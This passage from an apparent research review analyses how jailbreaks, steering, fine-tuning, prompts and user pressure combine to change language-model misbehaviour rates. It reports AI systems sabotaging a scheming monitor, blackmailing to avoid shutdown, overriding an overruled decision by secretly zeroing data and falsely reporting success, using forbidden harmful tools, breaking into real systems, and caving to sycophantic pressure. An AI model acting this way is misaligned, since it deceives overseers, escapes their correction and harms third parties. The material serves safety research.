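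| **Llama-2-7B, JSON** | 0% | 11.5% | 77% | 88.75% | 0 | −2 or lower |

Compliance steering raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers by 32 percentage points on plain requests and by 20 under attack. It did little to reduce refusals of harmless requests, because the original model refused only 2% of them and the steered one refused none. Elsewhere, the paper gives the harmful-answer rates on plain requests as 2% without steering and 38.5% with it, which would make the interaction −1.8 in log-odds.

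JSON steering added almost exactly the same number of percentage points with the attack as without it. In log-odds, it added less than 1 with the attack and at least 2.8 on plain requests. The 2.8 assumes a baseline failure rate of 0.75% on plain requests with no steering, about the highest rate consistent with zero failures in 400 trials.

Xiong and colleagues call this kind of steering a "force multiplier" for attacks. Their figures show interference on the log-odds scale, but their description fits better under Bliss independence, which treats the pressures as separate chances of failure. Bliss independence predicts joint rates of about 82% for Llama-3-8B with compliance steering and 80% for Llama-2-7B with JSON steering, and both observed rates are higher.

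Any conclusion from this experiment is uncertain. The rates are averages over 400 requests, some much easier to get answered than others, and such averaging can make effects appear to interfere in log-odds when they do not. The attack also adapts to each model, so the steered and unsteered models received different prompts. An attack that makes many attempts can magnify small differences too, as a task with many steps can.

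Steering added less when Xiong and colleagues combined it with two other automated attacks on Llama-2-7B. Without steering, the attacks succeeded on 10% and 20% of 50 requests. Compliance steering raised these rates to 20% and 34%. JSON steering raised them to 14% and 26%, a gain of only two or three requests. The first attack's combined rate of 14% is barely above the 11.5% that JSON steering alone produced on the larger set of requests.

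Steering may weaken a model's refusals partly for reasons that have little to do with what the vector represents. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. A vector for a file format could therefore weaken refusals just by disturbing the model.

### Where the amplification was weak

The size of the effect also depends on the model and the kind of prompt. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy and openness, on six models. They used harmful requests on their own and with each of two simple attack templates. The table gives the average change in the success rate, in percentage points, across all traits and steering strengths. It counts rises and falls alike, so it shows the size of the change but not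 whether steering made attacks more or less successful.

| Model | Plain requests | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| **Llama-2-7B** | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| **Gemma-7B** | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Steering usually had little effect on responses to plain requests. The attack templates didn't increase steering's effect at all in the smallest model, and barely increased it in Gemma. In the three larger Qwen models, steering had about three to eight times as much effect with a template as without one.

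Some of that increase would appear even if steering and the attacks added exactly in log-odds, because the same change in log-odds raises a rate of 40% by more percentage points than a rate of 4%. Li and colleagues plot the success rates of the attacks alone but don't give the exact numbers, so readers can't calculate the interaction precisely. In their most striking example, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 4% of requests with neither steering nor an attack, 42% with steering towards a trait labelled "self-awareness", and 80% with both steering and an attack. That example is unusual, since steering alone typically changed the rate by less than 15 points.

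Steering can also offset an attack. Depending on the trait, it raised attack success rates by up to 57 percentage points or lowered them by up to 50. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, while steering towards coordination with other AIs made them less so.

A better guide was how closely a vector lined up with the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and controls refusal. With the first template, this alignment explained at least 85% of the variation between traits in every model except the smallest, where it explained 2%. But when Li and colleagues removed the overlap from the vectors, the average effect of steering fell by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so removing it only partly reduces the risk.

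### Steering and prompting a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals as well, and steering can then weaken them further. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes a version of Qwen2.5-32B that researchers had trained to detect steering. They gave this version and the original 100 harmful requests, with and without steering towards compliance. The original complied with 1% of the requests without steering and 13% with the strongest steering. The fine-tuned version complied with 23% and 49%.

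The interaction is +14 percentage points but −1.5 in log-odds. If the effects added in log-odds, the joint rate would be 82%, but the observed rate was 49%. At the two lower steering strengths, the log-odds interaction was −0.2 and −0.7. This looks like saturation that grows with steering strength, but it depends heavily on a single compliant answer among the original model's 100. If the true baseline were 5%, which one compliant answer in 100 doesn't rule out, the interaction at the highest strength would disappear.

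Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that fine-tuning and a jailbreak prompt had a larger effect together than either had alone when the training data included the same prompt. A prompt that was not in the training data had only part of that effect.

### Many examples combined with other attacks

In the earliest of these studies, from 2024, Anil and colleagues combined long prompts full of bad examples with two other attacks, applying the added attack to each example. They also found that the effect of bad examples follows a power law.

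The first of the two was an attack in ordinary language that set the model's aims against each other. Adding it made a harmful reply more likely at every number of examples Anil and colleagues tried. An attacker who used both would therefore need fewer examples to reach a given success rate, and an elicitation distance measured with examples alone would be too long. They did not calculate an interaction, so the effects of the two attacks may have added, or one attack may have partly weakened or strengthened the other.

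The other attack was a string of characters found by a computer search with access to the model's internals. It greatly increased the probability of a harmful reply when the prompt contained no examples, but had much less effect when there were many. This may be saturation, with the examples already producing most of the effect the string could have. Anil and colleagues instead suspect that the string works only at a particular place in the prompt, and that each added example moves it, which would stop it from working.

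The two explanations have different implications for other combinations. Saturation would probably limit any string that worked by the same route as the examples. If the problem was position, a string less sensitive to where it appeared might avoid it, and the combination could then be far more effective. The experiment tested the combination in only one order, so it can't show which explanation is right.

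### How selection distorts the record

Published work overstates how often combining attacks helps, because most people who design attacks try many combinations and publish only the ones that work. Testing every pair on a fixed list gives a fairer estimate. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 132 ordered pairs of prompt transformations, and only 5% to 14% of the pairs, depending on the model, succeeded more often than either transformation alone.

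The figure is low partly because Bugnot and colleagues set aside about half of the pairs, for which too few prompts kept both changes. In many cases the first transformation, such as garbling or encrypting the request, left no recognisable trace of the second, so the model never faced both pressures. Among the pairs they compared, the share that succeeded more often than either transformation alone was roughly twice the overall figure. They compared each pair's success rate on the prompts that kept both changes with the rates for single transformations on all 520 prompts, and those two sets may differ in difficulty.

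Two transformations can also appear to amplify each other if the pair is compared only with the weaker one. One transformation succeeded between 47% and 70% of the time by itself, while most of the others succeeded less than 20% of the time. Adding the strong transformation to a weak one produced a large gain over the weak one, but the strong one alone generally did better than the pair.

Chance can also make a combination look better than its parts. Suppose 132 combinations all have a true success rate of 20%, the same as their parts, and a researcher tests each on 100 requests. The best will typically score about 30%. If the researcher publishes only that one, readers will see a gain of ten percentage points that doesn't exist. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Murphy and colleagues allowed for it when they ranked their attacks by using confidence intervals that account for the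 number of comparisons. Researchers can also retest the winning combination on new requests, where a lucky score should fall back towards 20%.

However, attackers also select pairs. Even 5% of 132 pairs is about seven, and an attacker needs only one. They may have to search again for each model, since no pair in the study by Bugnot and colleagues improved on its parts in all three models tested. In the travel insurer's case, nobody chose the assistant's training, system prompt and persistent customer to produce false promises together. Success rates from hand-picked attacks are likely to be too high for accidental combinations like that one.

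## How do instructions, incentives and user pressure combine in conversations and agents?

Many of the pressures on a deployed model come from people who aren't trying to make it misbehave. A manager sends a reminder about a deadline, a software team gives a risky tool a bland name, or a customer keeps repeating a mistaken claim. These pressures can combine without anyone planning it. For a few combinations, researchers have measured the model's behaviour under neither pressure, each one alone, and both together. The results range from effects that add almost exactly in log-odds to reversals, where a pressure that makes a behaviour more likely on its own makes it less likely when combined with another.

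### Deadlines, threats and the names of tools

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) presents 979 workplace scenarios in which an agent can choose between a safe tool and a harmful tool to finish its task. The system prompt names the harmful tool, describes the damage it would do and forbids its use. Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault lies in the software behind the tool, not in its request. It can keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool.

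At level 0 the agent has only its task. If it gives up or uses all 12 turns, it moves to level 1 and receives a message that adds some pressure. There are 12 such messages, each more severe than the last. Each run uses only one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, shortages of computing resources, offers of more power, threats to the agent's existence, or signs that nobody is checking its work. The run ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or gets through all the levels. A model's score is the percentage of runs in which it used the harmful tool.

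Across 12 models, the average score rose from 18.6% at level 0 to 46.9% at level 12. It varied little by kind of pressure, from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for financial losses.

*Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) also tested harmless names for the harmful tool. For example, a tool for using "fake" data became a tool for using "synthetic" data. The warnings about the tool's consequences stayed the same. With harmless names, the average score under pressure rose to 64.2%. OpenAI's o3 used the harmful tool in 2.2% of runs without pressure, 10.5% with pressure, and 40.3% with both pressure and a harmless name.

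To see how the pressures combine for o3, we also need its failure rate with harmless names and no pressure, which those three figures leave out. We can estimate that rate because Sehwag and colleagues report the level at which failures happened. With harmless names, 41.8% of o3's failures came at level 0, before any pressure message, which implies a failure rate of about 16.8% without pressure. The same calculation gives the missing rate for the other models. The last two columns of the table give the interaction in percentage points and in log-odds.

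| Model | Neither | Harmless name only | Pressure only | Both | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 2.2% | 16.8% | 10.5% | 40.3% | +15 | −0.4 |
| **o4-mini** | 7.8% | 33.2% | 15.8% | 59.3% | +18 | +0.3 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 3.6% | 21.4% | 12.2% | 47.1% | +17 | −0.1 |
| **GPT-4o** | 4.7% | 18.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% | +1 | −0.9 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 37.1% | 49.9% | 79.0% | 84.3% | −8 | −0.2 |

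The two effects nearly add in log-odds. For Claude Sonnet 4, the observed joint rate is 47%, compared with 50% predicted by adding log-odds and 30% by adding percentages. Across all 12 models, the interaction ranges from −8 to +18 percentage points, but in log-odds it is within half a unit of zero for every model except GPT-4o. The log-odds interaction is slightly negative for 11 of the 12 models, which could result simply from averaging over easy and hard scenarios.

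GPT-4o also failed under less pressure when the harmful tool had a harmless name. Among the runs in which it eventually used the tool, it did so at an average pressure level of 3.4 when the name was harmless and 5.8 when it was harmful. A tester who used harmful names would therefore overestimate how much pressure GPT-4o could withstand in a company that used harmless ones.

These scores, though, partly reflect the length of the run as well as the pressure. An agent has at most 12 turns at level 0 but up to 156 by the end of level 12, and the safe tool never works in any of them. If o3 had the same 2.2% chance of giving in at each of the 13 levels, whatever the messages said, it would fail in 25% of runs, but it failed in only 10.5%. The comparison is rough, because scenarios differ and o3 may be almost certain to hold out in many of them, but it shows that o3's rise from 2.2% to 10.5% doesn't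 by itself prove that the messages had any effect. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, and that model reached 78%, so something must have made it more likely to give in as the run went on.

Sehwag and colleagues have some evidence that the pressure messages affect behaviour. With harmful names, more than 90% of GPT-4o's failures came immediately after a pressure message, with no further attempt to use the safe tool. But a neutral reminder to finish the task might have had a similar effect. More of o3's failures with harmful names came at level 1 than at any other level, even though the first message is the mildest. Runs of the same length with neutral reminders would separate the effect of pressure from that of being asked again, but none of the conditions used for the scores included them.

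Two other features of the design limit what it can show about combinations. The messages become more severe as their senders become more senior, from automated systems to executives or board members, so the effects of severity and rank can't be separated. Each score also counts every failure up to that level, so it can't fall as the levels rise. If a message made a model more careful, the score would only rise more slowly, so the experiment can't show whether added pressure ever reduces failures.

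### An obliging system prompt and a pushy user

In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how the system prompt affects a model's response to a manipulative user. They used multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, and the user always suggested a wrong answer. The system prompt told the model either to put accuracy first or to make the user feel satisfied and agreed with. The user could also add any combination of four kinds of remark: an order to obey, an insult to the model's competence, a promise of approval for the desired answer, and a demand that the model treat the user's version of reality as correct. Together, these options give 32 versions of the prompt.

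Another model judged whether each reply gave in to the wrong suggestion. An and colleagues then fitted a formula to the log-odds of giving in, with terms for each pressure and for the interaction between the system prompt and each kind of remark. The table is calculated from their results for one pair of pressures, the obliging system prompt and the demand about reality. Each figure is the increase in log-odds over the accuracy-first prompt with no such demand, averaged over the other three kinds of remark.

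| Model | Obliging prompt only | Demand only | Both, if they add | Both, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B** | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| **GPT-5** | 2.8 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

In Qwen3-32B, the effects of the system prompt and the user's remarks nearly add up. None of the interactions between them was statistically significant in this model or in the two smaller open Qwen3 models. The table shows some interference for GPT-5, but it isn't statistically significant either.

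In Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, the demand made the model more likely to give in under the accuracy-first prompt and less likely under the obliging one. No order-preserving change of scale can remove this reversal. Differences in difficulty between the questions can't explain it either, because if the demand made giving in more likely on every question, it would also raise the average.

An and colleagues suggest that these models may have some built-in moderation that operates under certain objectives. Perhaps an instruction to please the user, followed by a user who insists on defining reality, looks more like manipulation than either does alone, but the experiment doesn't test this. The same two pressures add in one model and partly cancel in another, even when both come from the same developer, as Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Max do, which is a practical difficulty for a company.

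The simplest pressure, an order to obey, had opposite effects in different models without any contribution from the system prompt. On average, it made GPT-5 and the three open Qwen3 models more likely to accept the wrong answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max less likely.

This evidence has two gaps. The user suggests a wrong answer in every version, so even the condition with neither pressure includes some mild pressure. The experiment also covers every combination of the four remarks, but the formula has no terms for interactions between them, so we can't use it to tell whether an insult makes a demand about reality more effective.

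Users also apply pressure over several messages. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) wrote 198 short conversations for *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. In each, the user asks for advice while expressing a debatable view, then objects to the reply or insists on a stronger version of the view, without giving new evidence. In one, the user wants to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency and complains that the model is being too cautious.

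Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view after the second message in 73.2% of the conversations. GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of a subset of 100. Human coders judged that 49.1% of Claude's revisions and 62.3% of GPT-4o's were responses to pressure alone, while 18.4% and 11.2%, respectively, rested on a good reason. Both models resisted pressure most when the user's claim could be checked against facts, and least on personal and professional matters.

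These rates show that a single objection can be enough, but not how the effects of repeated objections add up. Vishwarupe and colleagues sent only one objection and had no comparison group in which the user replied neutrally, so some of the movement might have happened after any second message. Testing whether a third or fourth objection adds as much as the first would require conversations of different lengths, some in which the user keeps objecting and some in which the user replies neutrally. The neutral conversations are especially important because each objection also makes the conversation longer, and OpenAI has raised concerns about weaker safeguards in long conversations.

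### When two security instructions do worse than one

Pressures towards good behaviour can interfere with each other too. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, studied email agents that decide whether to follow or block the links in a message. The main measure was recall, the percentage of phishing emails that the agent blocked. The user prompt contained the email and a request to assess it. In one experiment, the system prompt and the user prompt were each either neutral or focused on security.

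| Model | Both prompts neutral | Security in user prompt only | Security in system prompt only | Security in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 52.8% | 67.4% | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 45.1% | 71.1% | 97.8% | 93.1% |

For Gemini 3 Flash, adding the two prompts' separate gains in percentage points predicts a recall of 113% when they are used together, which is impossible, while adding them in log-odds predicts 99.2%. The observed recall was 85.7%, so the interaction is −27.4 percentage points, or −3.0 in log-odds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the interaction is −30.7 percentage points, or −2.3 in log-odds.

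The security-focused user prompt reduced the number of phishing emails that got through from 472 in every 1,000 to 326 when used alone, but increased it from 15 to 143 when added to the system prompt. This is another reversal, and it appears in both models. A ceiling effect can't explain it, because if the system prompt had simply left no room for improvement, recall with both prompts would have stayed near 98.5%.

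Averaging across system prompts can hide how much the wording of the user prompt matters. Litvak reports that the user prompt had an average effect on Gemini 3 Flash of only +0.9 percentage points, which combines a 14.6-point gain under the neutral system prompt with a 12.8-point loss under the security one.

An agent's recall can fall without the agent getting worse at its job, because recall doesn't count legitimate emails that are wrongly blocked. An agent that blocks every email has 100% recall and is useless. In Litvak's wider tests of 11 models, a persona that put security first let through only 7% of phishing emails on average, but it also blocked 57% of legitimate ones. The security-focused system prompt in the smaller experiment may likewise have made the Gemini models suspicious of almost everything, and the user prompt may have made them more selective. The table gives no rates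 for legitimate emails, so this remains uncertain. A later combination of the security-focused system prompt with a more balanced user prompt caught about 80% of phishing emails and wrongly blocked about 9% of legitimate ones, which makes it much more usable than its recall alone suggests.

Another possibility is that a specific instruction displaces a general one. When Litvak told models to concentrate on whether the sender's web domain matched the links in an email, weak detectors improved greatly, but Claude Haiku 4.5's average detection rate for phishing emails fell from 94.6% to 75.4%. The instruction asked models to prioritise this clue, but Litvak found that they treated it as almost the only one. Something similar may have happened when the Gemini models received two sets of security instructions.

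Instructions that have nothing to do with security can do more damage than a badly matched pair. Agents given an efficiency-first persona, which described them as assistants mainly concerned with avoiding delays, let through 55% of phishing emails on average. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% with the security-first persona and 97% with the efficiency-first one. A company could easily write an efficiency-first prompt without thinking of it as a security decision.

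The side effects of an instruction also depend on the model. When Litvak gave models permission to override the domain check under certain conditions, the rate at which they blocked legitimate emails rose by 2.6 percentage points in one model and by 65 in another. A company that switches models may therefore need to test its prompts again.

### Goals, threats and opportunities for sabotage

A single task may also give an agent both a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. Safety researchers worry especially about scheming, in which a model covertly works against its overseers to further its own goal. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models for scheming using honeypots, which are coding tasks in Google's own alignment research software that give the model a chance to weaken a safeguard.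 In one, the model reviews an upgrade to a monitor that looks for scheming by models like itself.

The researchers added two kinds of prompt that could give a model a motive, separately and together. "Agency" prompts encouraged the model to think about its situation or pursue goals with determination. Others gave it a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the team's summary of the work, no Gemini model schemed without an added prompt. With agency prompts alone, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only with two of the ten versions of the agency prompt. With both kinds of prompt, that model schemed more often than in the baseline settings on every honeypot. It schemed most often when the task involved a monitor for models like itself, so the opportunity mattered as well as the motive.

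An agency prompt that usually has no effect alone can contribute to scheming in combination, which looks like amplification. But no model schemed without an added prompt, so the baseline rate is too low to measure, and the two effects could still add, or even interfere, in log-odds.

It is also unclear what the hidden goal adds, because a model that pursues a goal given in its prompt may be following instructions or playing a part. The DeepMind team describes Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as more willing to role-play than Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which often ignored the added prompts. The results are good evidence that the honeypots can detect scheming when it occurs, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a model acquired such a goal in training.

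A companion study by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) instead started with misbehaviour and removed possible causes. Their system, Gram, uses one model to simulate a workplace while another acts as an agent in it. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs, and in up to 8% when the simulating model was told to provoke them. A third model, the investigator, then rebuilt some failures in a fixed setting and changed one detail at a time.

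In one of these cases, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. Deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%, a drop of about 3.5 in log-odds, so the rest of the scenario produced almost no sabotage without that threat. Also deleting a description of the model as a powerful agent in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) reduced sabotage further. The threat might have been nearly sufficient by itself, or it might have worked mainly in combination with the description. To find out which, a tester would need to measure the sabotage rate with the threat but without the description.

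Removing causes one at a time has another weakness, because the investigator first adjusts the setting until the misbehaviour recurs reliably. Järviniemi and colleagues warned that almost any change to a scenario selected this way is likely to lower the rate. Selection may explain some of the drop, though a fall to one-thirtieth of the original rate is large. Lindner and colleagues also found that sabotage tended to fall close to zero when they made the simulations more realistic and removed nudges. Gemini sometimes identified a scenario as fiction and played along, so this finding suggests that a test's artificiality may itself be one of the pressures on the model.

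Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment experiments varied whether a model's assigned goal conflicted with a fictional company's goal and whether the model was threatened with replacement. Models from several developers took harmful actions, including blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, and they look for new failures in newer models.

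The clearest case of sabotage in these tests came from a scenario in which an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project lead has overruled the objection and restricted the agent's right to post in the discussion. The training run is due to start that night, with safety checks switched off. The system prompt describes the agent as the team's technical leader in practice, though not in title. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid its actions in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the key data with zeros and reported that the job had succeeded. Among the other 11 models, only one interfered secretly, in one run of 20, although several often blocked or changed the experiment openly.

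Google found no unprompted scheming in honeypot tests of a preview version of the same model. The contrast shows how much depends on the situation, but not which pressure was responsible, because all 20 runs combined a moral objection, a rebuke, a deadline, a position of trust and an easy opportunity. Lynch and colleagues found this scenario by searching for failures and refining it against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rate in these runs is no guide to ordinary use. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference that means little with so few runs.

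### Real break-ins during tests

In 2026, several such pressures acted together outside a simulation. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

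Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The report found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

At least three influences pushed towards the break-ins. The task called for hacking, the instructions said that nothing was real, and the internet connection put real targets within reach. Evidence that the systems were real should have discouraged the break-ins. Because all of these influences were present in each incident, the incidents can't show whether a model would have stopped if its instructions had not mentioned a simulation, or if the task had been less demanding.

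Investigators could rebuild the tests in a sealed environment and vary the instructions and the task separately. But in a sealed environment the statement that nothing is real would be true, and any signs that something was real would be fakes that a capable model might recognise. Reproducing the original conditions exactly would mean giving the models access to other people's systems again.

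## Why do some pressures add up while others saturate or cancel?

Most experiments on combined pressures record how often a model misbehaved, which rarely shows why the pressures combined as they did. Studies that looked inside models or counted more than one kind of error support four explanations. Pressures may push a model along the same internal direction. They may change how readily it refuses requests without changing how well it recognises harm. Training may install a behaviour that only certain contexts trigger. Pressures may also work through separate mechanisms, which can overlap or interfere with each other. Several of these explanations can be true of one model, but they predict different results when pressures are combined.

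### One shared direction

Suppose that training, prompts and steering all move a model's activations along the same line. If x₀ is the starting position and each pressure adds its own distance, then:

x = x₀ + d₁ + d₂

probability of the behaviour = f(x)

Here f is a curve that rises with x. If f converts log-odds to probability, the pressures add in log-odds, as in the formula that Bigelow and colleagues derived for steering and examples. If f levels off early, the pressures saturate. Either way, they add exactly on the scale of x, so a shared direction can't produce a reversal as long as f keeps rising. If the pressures share a direction, enough steering backwards along it would also undo the effect of training.

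Persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, fit this pattern. Researchers can extract them using only a plain description of the trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), stronger steering makes a trait steadily more pronounced, and steering the other way suppresses it. Fine-tuning can act similarly. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), it can in effect add a constant vector to a model's activations.

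Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a candidate for a shared direction in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on bad advice or insecure code, then compared it before and after with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features. Of 2.1 million features, the one that most strongly controlled misalignment was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Adding its vector to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced misalignment. Jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character also activate the feature strongly. Training, steering and prompts therefore all act on the same feature, but these results don't show how much misbehaviour training and a prompt would produce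 together.

The feature can also become more active before any misbehaviour appears. When bad examples made up 5% of the training data, its activity rose substantially, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. On the log-odds scale, a move from −9 to −6 raises the rate of misbehaviour only from 0.01% to 0.25%, which a test of 200 questions would probably miss. But a prompt that adds 6 would then raise the rate to 50%, compared with 4.7% if the model had still been at −9.

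However, misbehaviour varies along more than one dimension. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by steering with any single feature.

#### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader direction. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as editor and ghost, and averaged each model's activations across these roles. They then subtracted this average from the activations for the model's normal replies, which gave a vector pointing from other characters towards the default assistant.

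Jailbreaks that assigned the model a harmful character raised the rate of harmful responses from 0.5–4.5% to 65.3–88.5%, depending on the model. Steering towards the assistant lowered these rates considerably, while steering away from it raised them only slightly. That small increase may not mean the effect saturated, because when rates are already high, a few percentage points can be a large change in log-odds. A rise from 88.5% to 95%, for example, would be 0.9 in log-odds.

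Lu and colleagues also measured how models moved along this axis in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it in philosophical discussions about AI and in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, even though the users weren't attempting a jailbreak.

Lu and colleagues conclude that this drift depends more on the latest user message than on where the model was before. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. If they are right, long conversations are risky mainly because they lead users to write messages that would move the model at any point, and repeating the same objection would not push it steadily further along the axis.

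*ContextEcho* (2026) complicates this account. It tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in their tone and self-descriptions. Compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary, did not reliably reset this drift, so something in the earlier context must have kept affecting these models. Conversations of 15 turns may be too short to show such an effect in coding.

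Distance from the assistant end also predicts harmful answers only moderately well. Lu and colleagues gave models a role, measured their position after one reply, then asked a harmful question. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models playing an angel or a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but those playing a demon gave harmful answers more often. Moving away from the assistant end seems to make harmful behaviour possible, but whether it happens seems to depend on other directions.

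A countermeasure supports the same conclusion. Activation capping moves the model's position on this axis back to a set limit whenever it falls below that limit. This cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss of performance on standard tests. If the jailbreaks worked only through this axis, a tight enough cap should stop nearly all of them. The remaining 40% or so may have used other routes, or the cap may have been too loose, since Lu and colleagues chose a setting that preserved the model's abilities.

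### A shifted threshold

If a smoke alarm goes off more often, it may have become better at detecting fires, or it may just be more sensitive to burnt toast. A model that refuses more harmful requests presents the same ambiguity. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities by also counting refusals of harmless requests. If H is the share of harmful requests refused and F is the share of harmless requests refused, then:

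d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share to the probit scale. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate harmful from harmless requests. A lower c means the model refuses more readily, whatever the request. If two pressures change only c, their effects should add on the probit scale, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests should rise or fall together.

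Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this to 13 models. They wrote eight types of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. Some types favoured answering, while others favoured refusing or asking for clarification. Prompt type accounted for 29% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% for d′. Clearer instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 and had no significant effect on d′.

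The average c was 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 with prompts that favoured refusal. At a d′ of about 2.4, close to the study's average, that difference would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. c shifted in the same direction in all 13 models.

Some of the measurements are rough. Ten open models answered 850 requests each, but the three leading commercial models answered only 28 to 30. A small language model classified the replies, and the final labels matched a human rater's on 69% of a sample of 105. Each system prompt had a single priority, so the study doesn't show how two such prompts combine. Because d′ depends only on refusals, it can't show whether a model recognised a request as harmful but answered it anyway.

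*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) examined this last question by comparing models' activations for harmful requests and matched harmless ones. Role-play prompts cut refusal rates from 41–99% to about 10% or less. In the later layers of three models, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength while the model read the request. At the start of the reply, 9% to 14% remained when the model complied, compared with 26% to 30% when it still refused. The models apparently still detected the harm, but it influenced their replies less.

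Jailbreaks differ in which internal signals they suppress. *HARC* (2026) compared three and found that one suppressed the model's refusal signal but left its harmfulness signal intact. Another reduced the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal, and the third suppressed both. Two attacks on the refusal signal might saturate, while combining attacks on different signals could remove two separate obstacles to a harmful answer.

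Steering can also shift the threshold. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made 11 steering vectors from different kinds of request that models decline, including hate speech, questions with missing information and tasks beyond a model's abilities. With every vector, stronger steering increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The vectors differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Those based on incomplete questions, for example, led to brief expressions of confusion.

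### Behaviour that only some contexts switch on

Some behaviour may need both training that installs it and a context that switches it on, an arrangement known as gating. Let T be 1 if the model has had the training and 0 if not, and let C be 1 or 0 in the same way for the context. Then:

log-odds = b + tT + kC + gTC

With a gate, the interaction term g is large, while the separate effects of training (t) and context (k) are small. If the baseline log-odds b is −9, t and k are both 1, and g is 8, either pressure alone leaves the rate of the behaviour below 0.04%, but the two together raise it to 73%. Without g, the joint rate would be 0.09%. Testing the training and the context separately would not reveal this interaction.

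*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows that a trigger can confine trained misbehaviour loosely or tightly. In its experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a fixed trigger as its system message. With the trigger present, the models gave misaligned answers to general questions about 61% to 63% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, much of this misbehaviour also appeared without the trigger, and a score for how far the trigger confined it averaged 19.9. A change to the training that preserved the model's default persona raised the score to between 56.6 and 65.4, while the trigger remained as effective as before. Protecting a model's ordinary behaviour can therefore make the effect of training depend more on context, so that tests without the trigger detect less of the misbehaviour.

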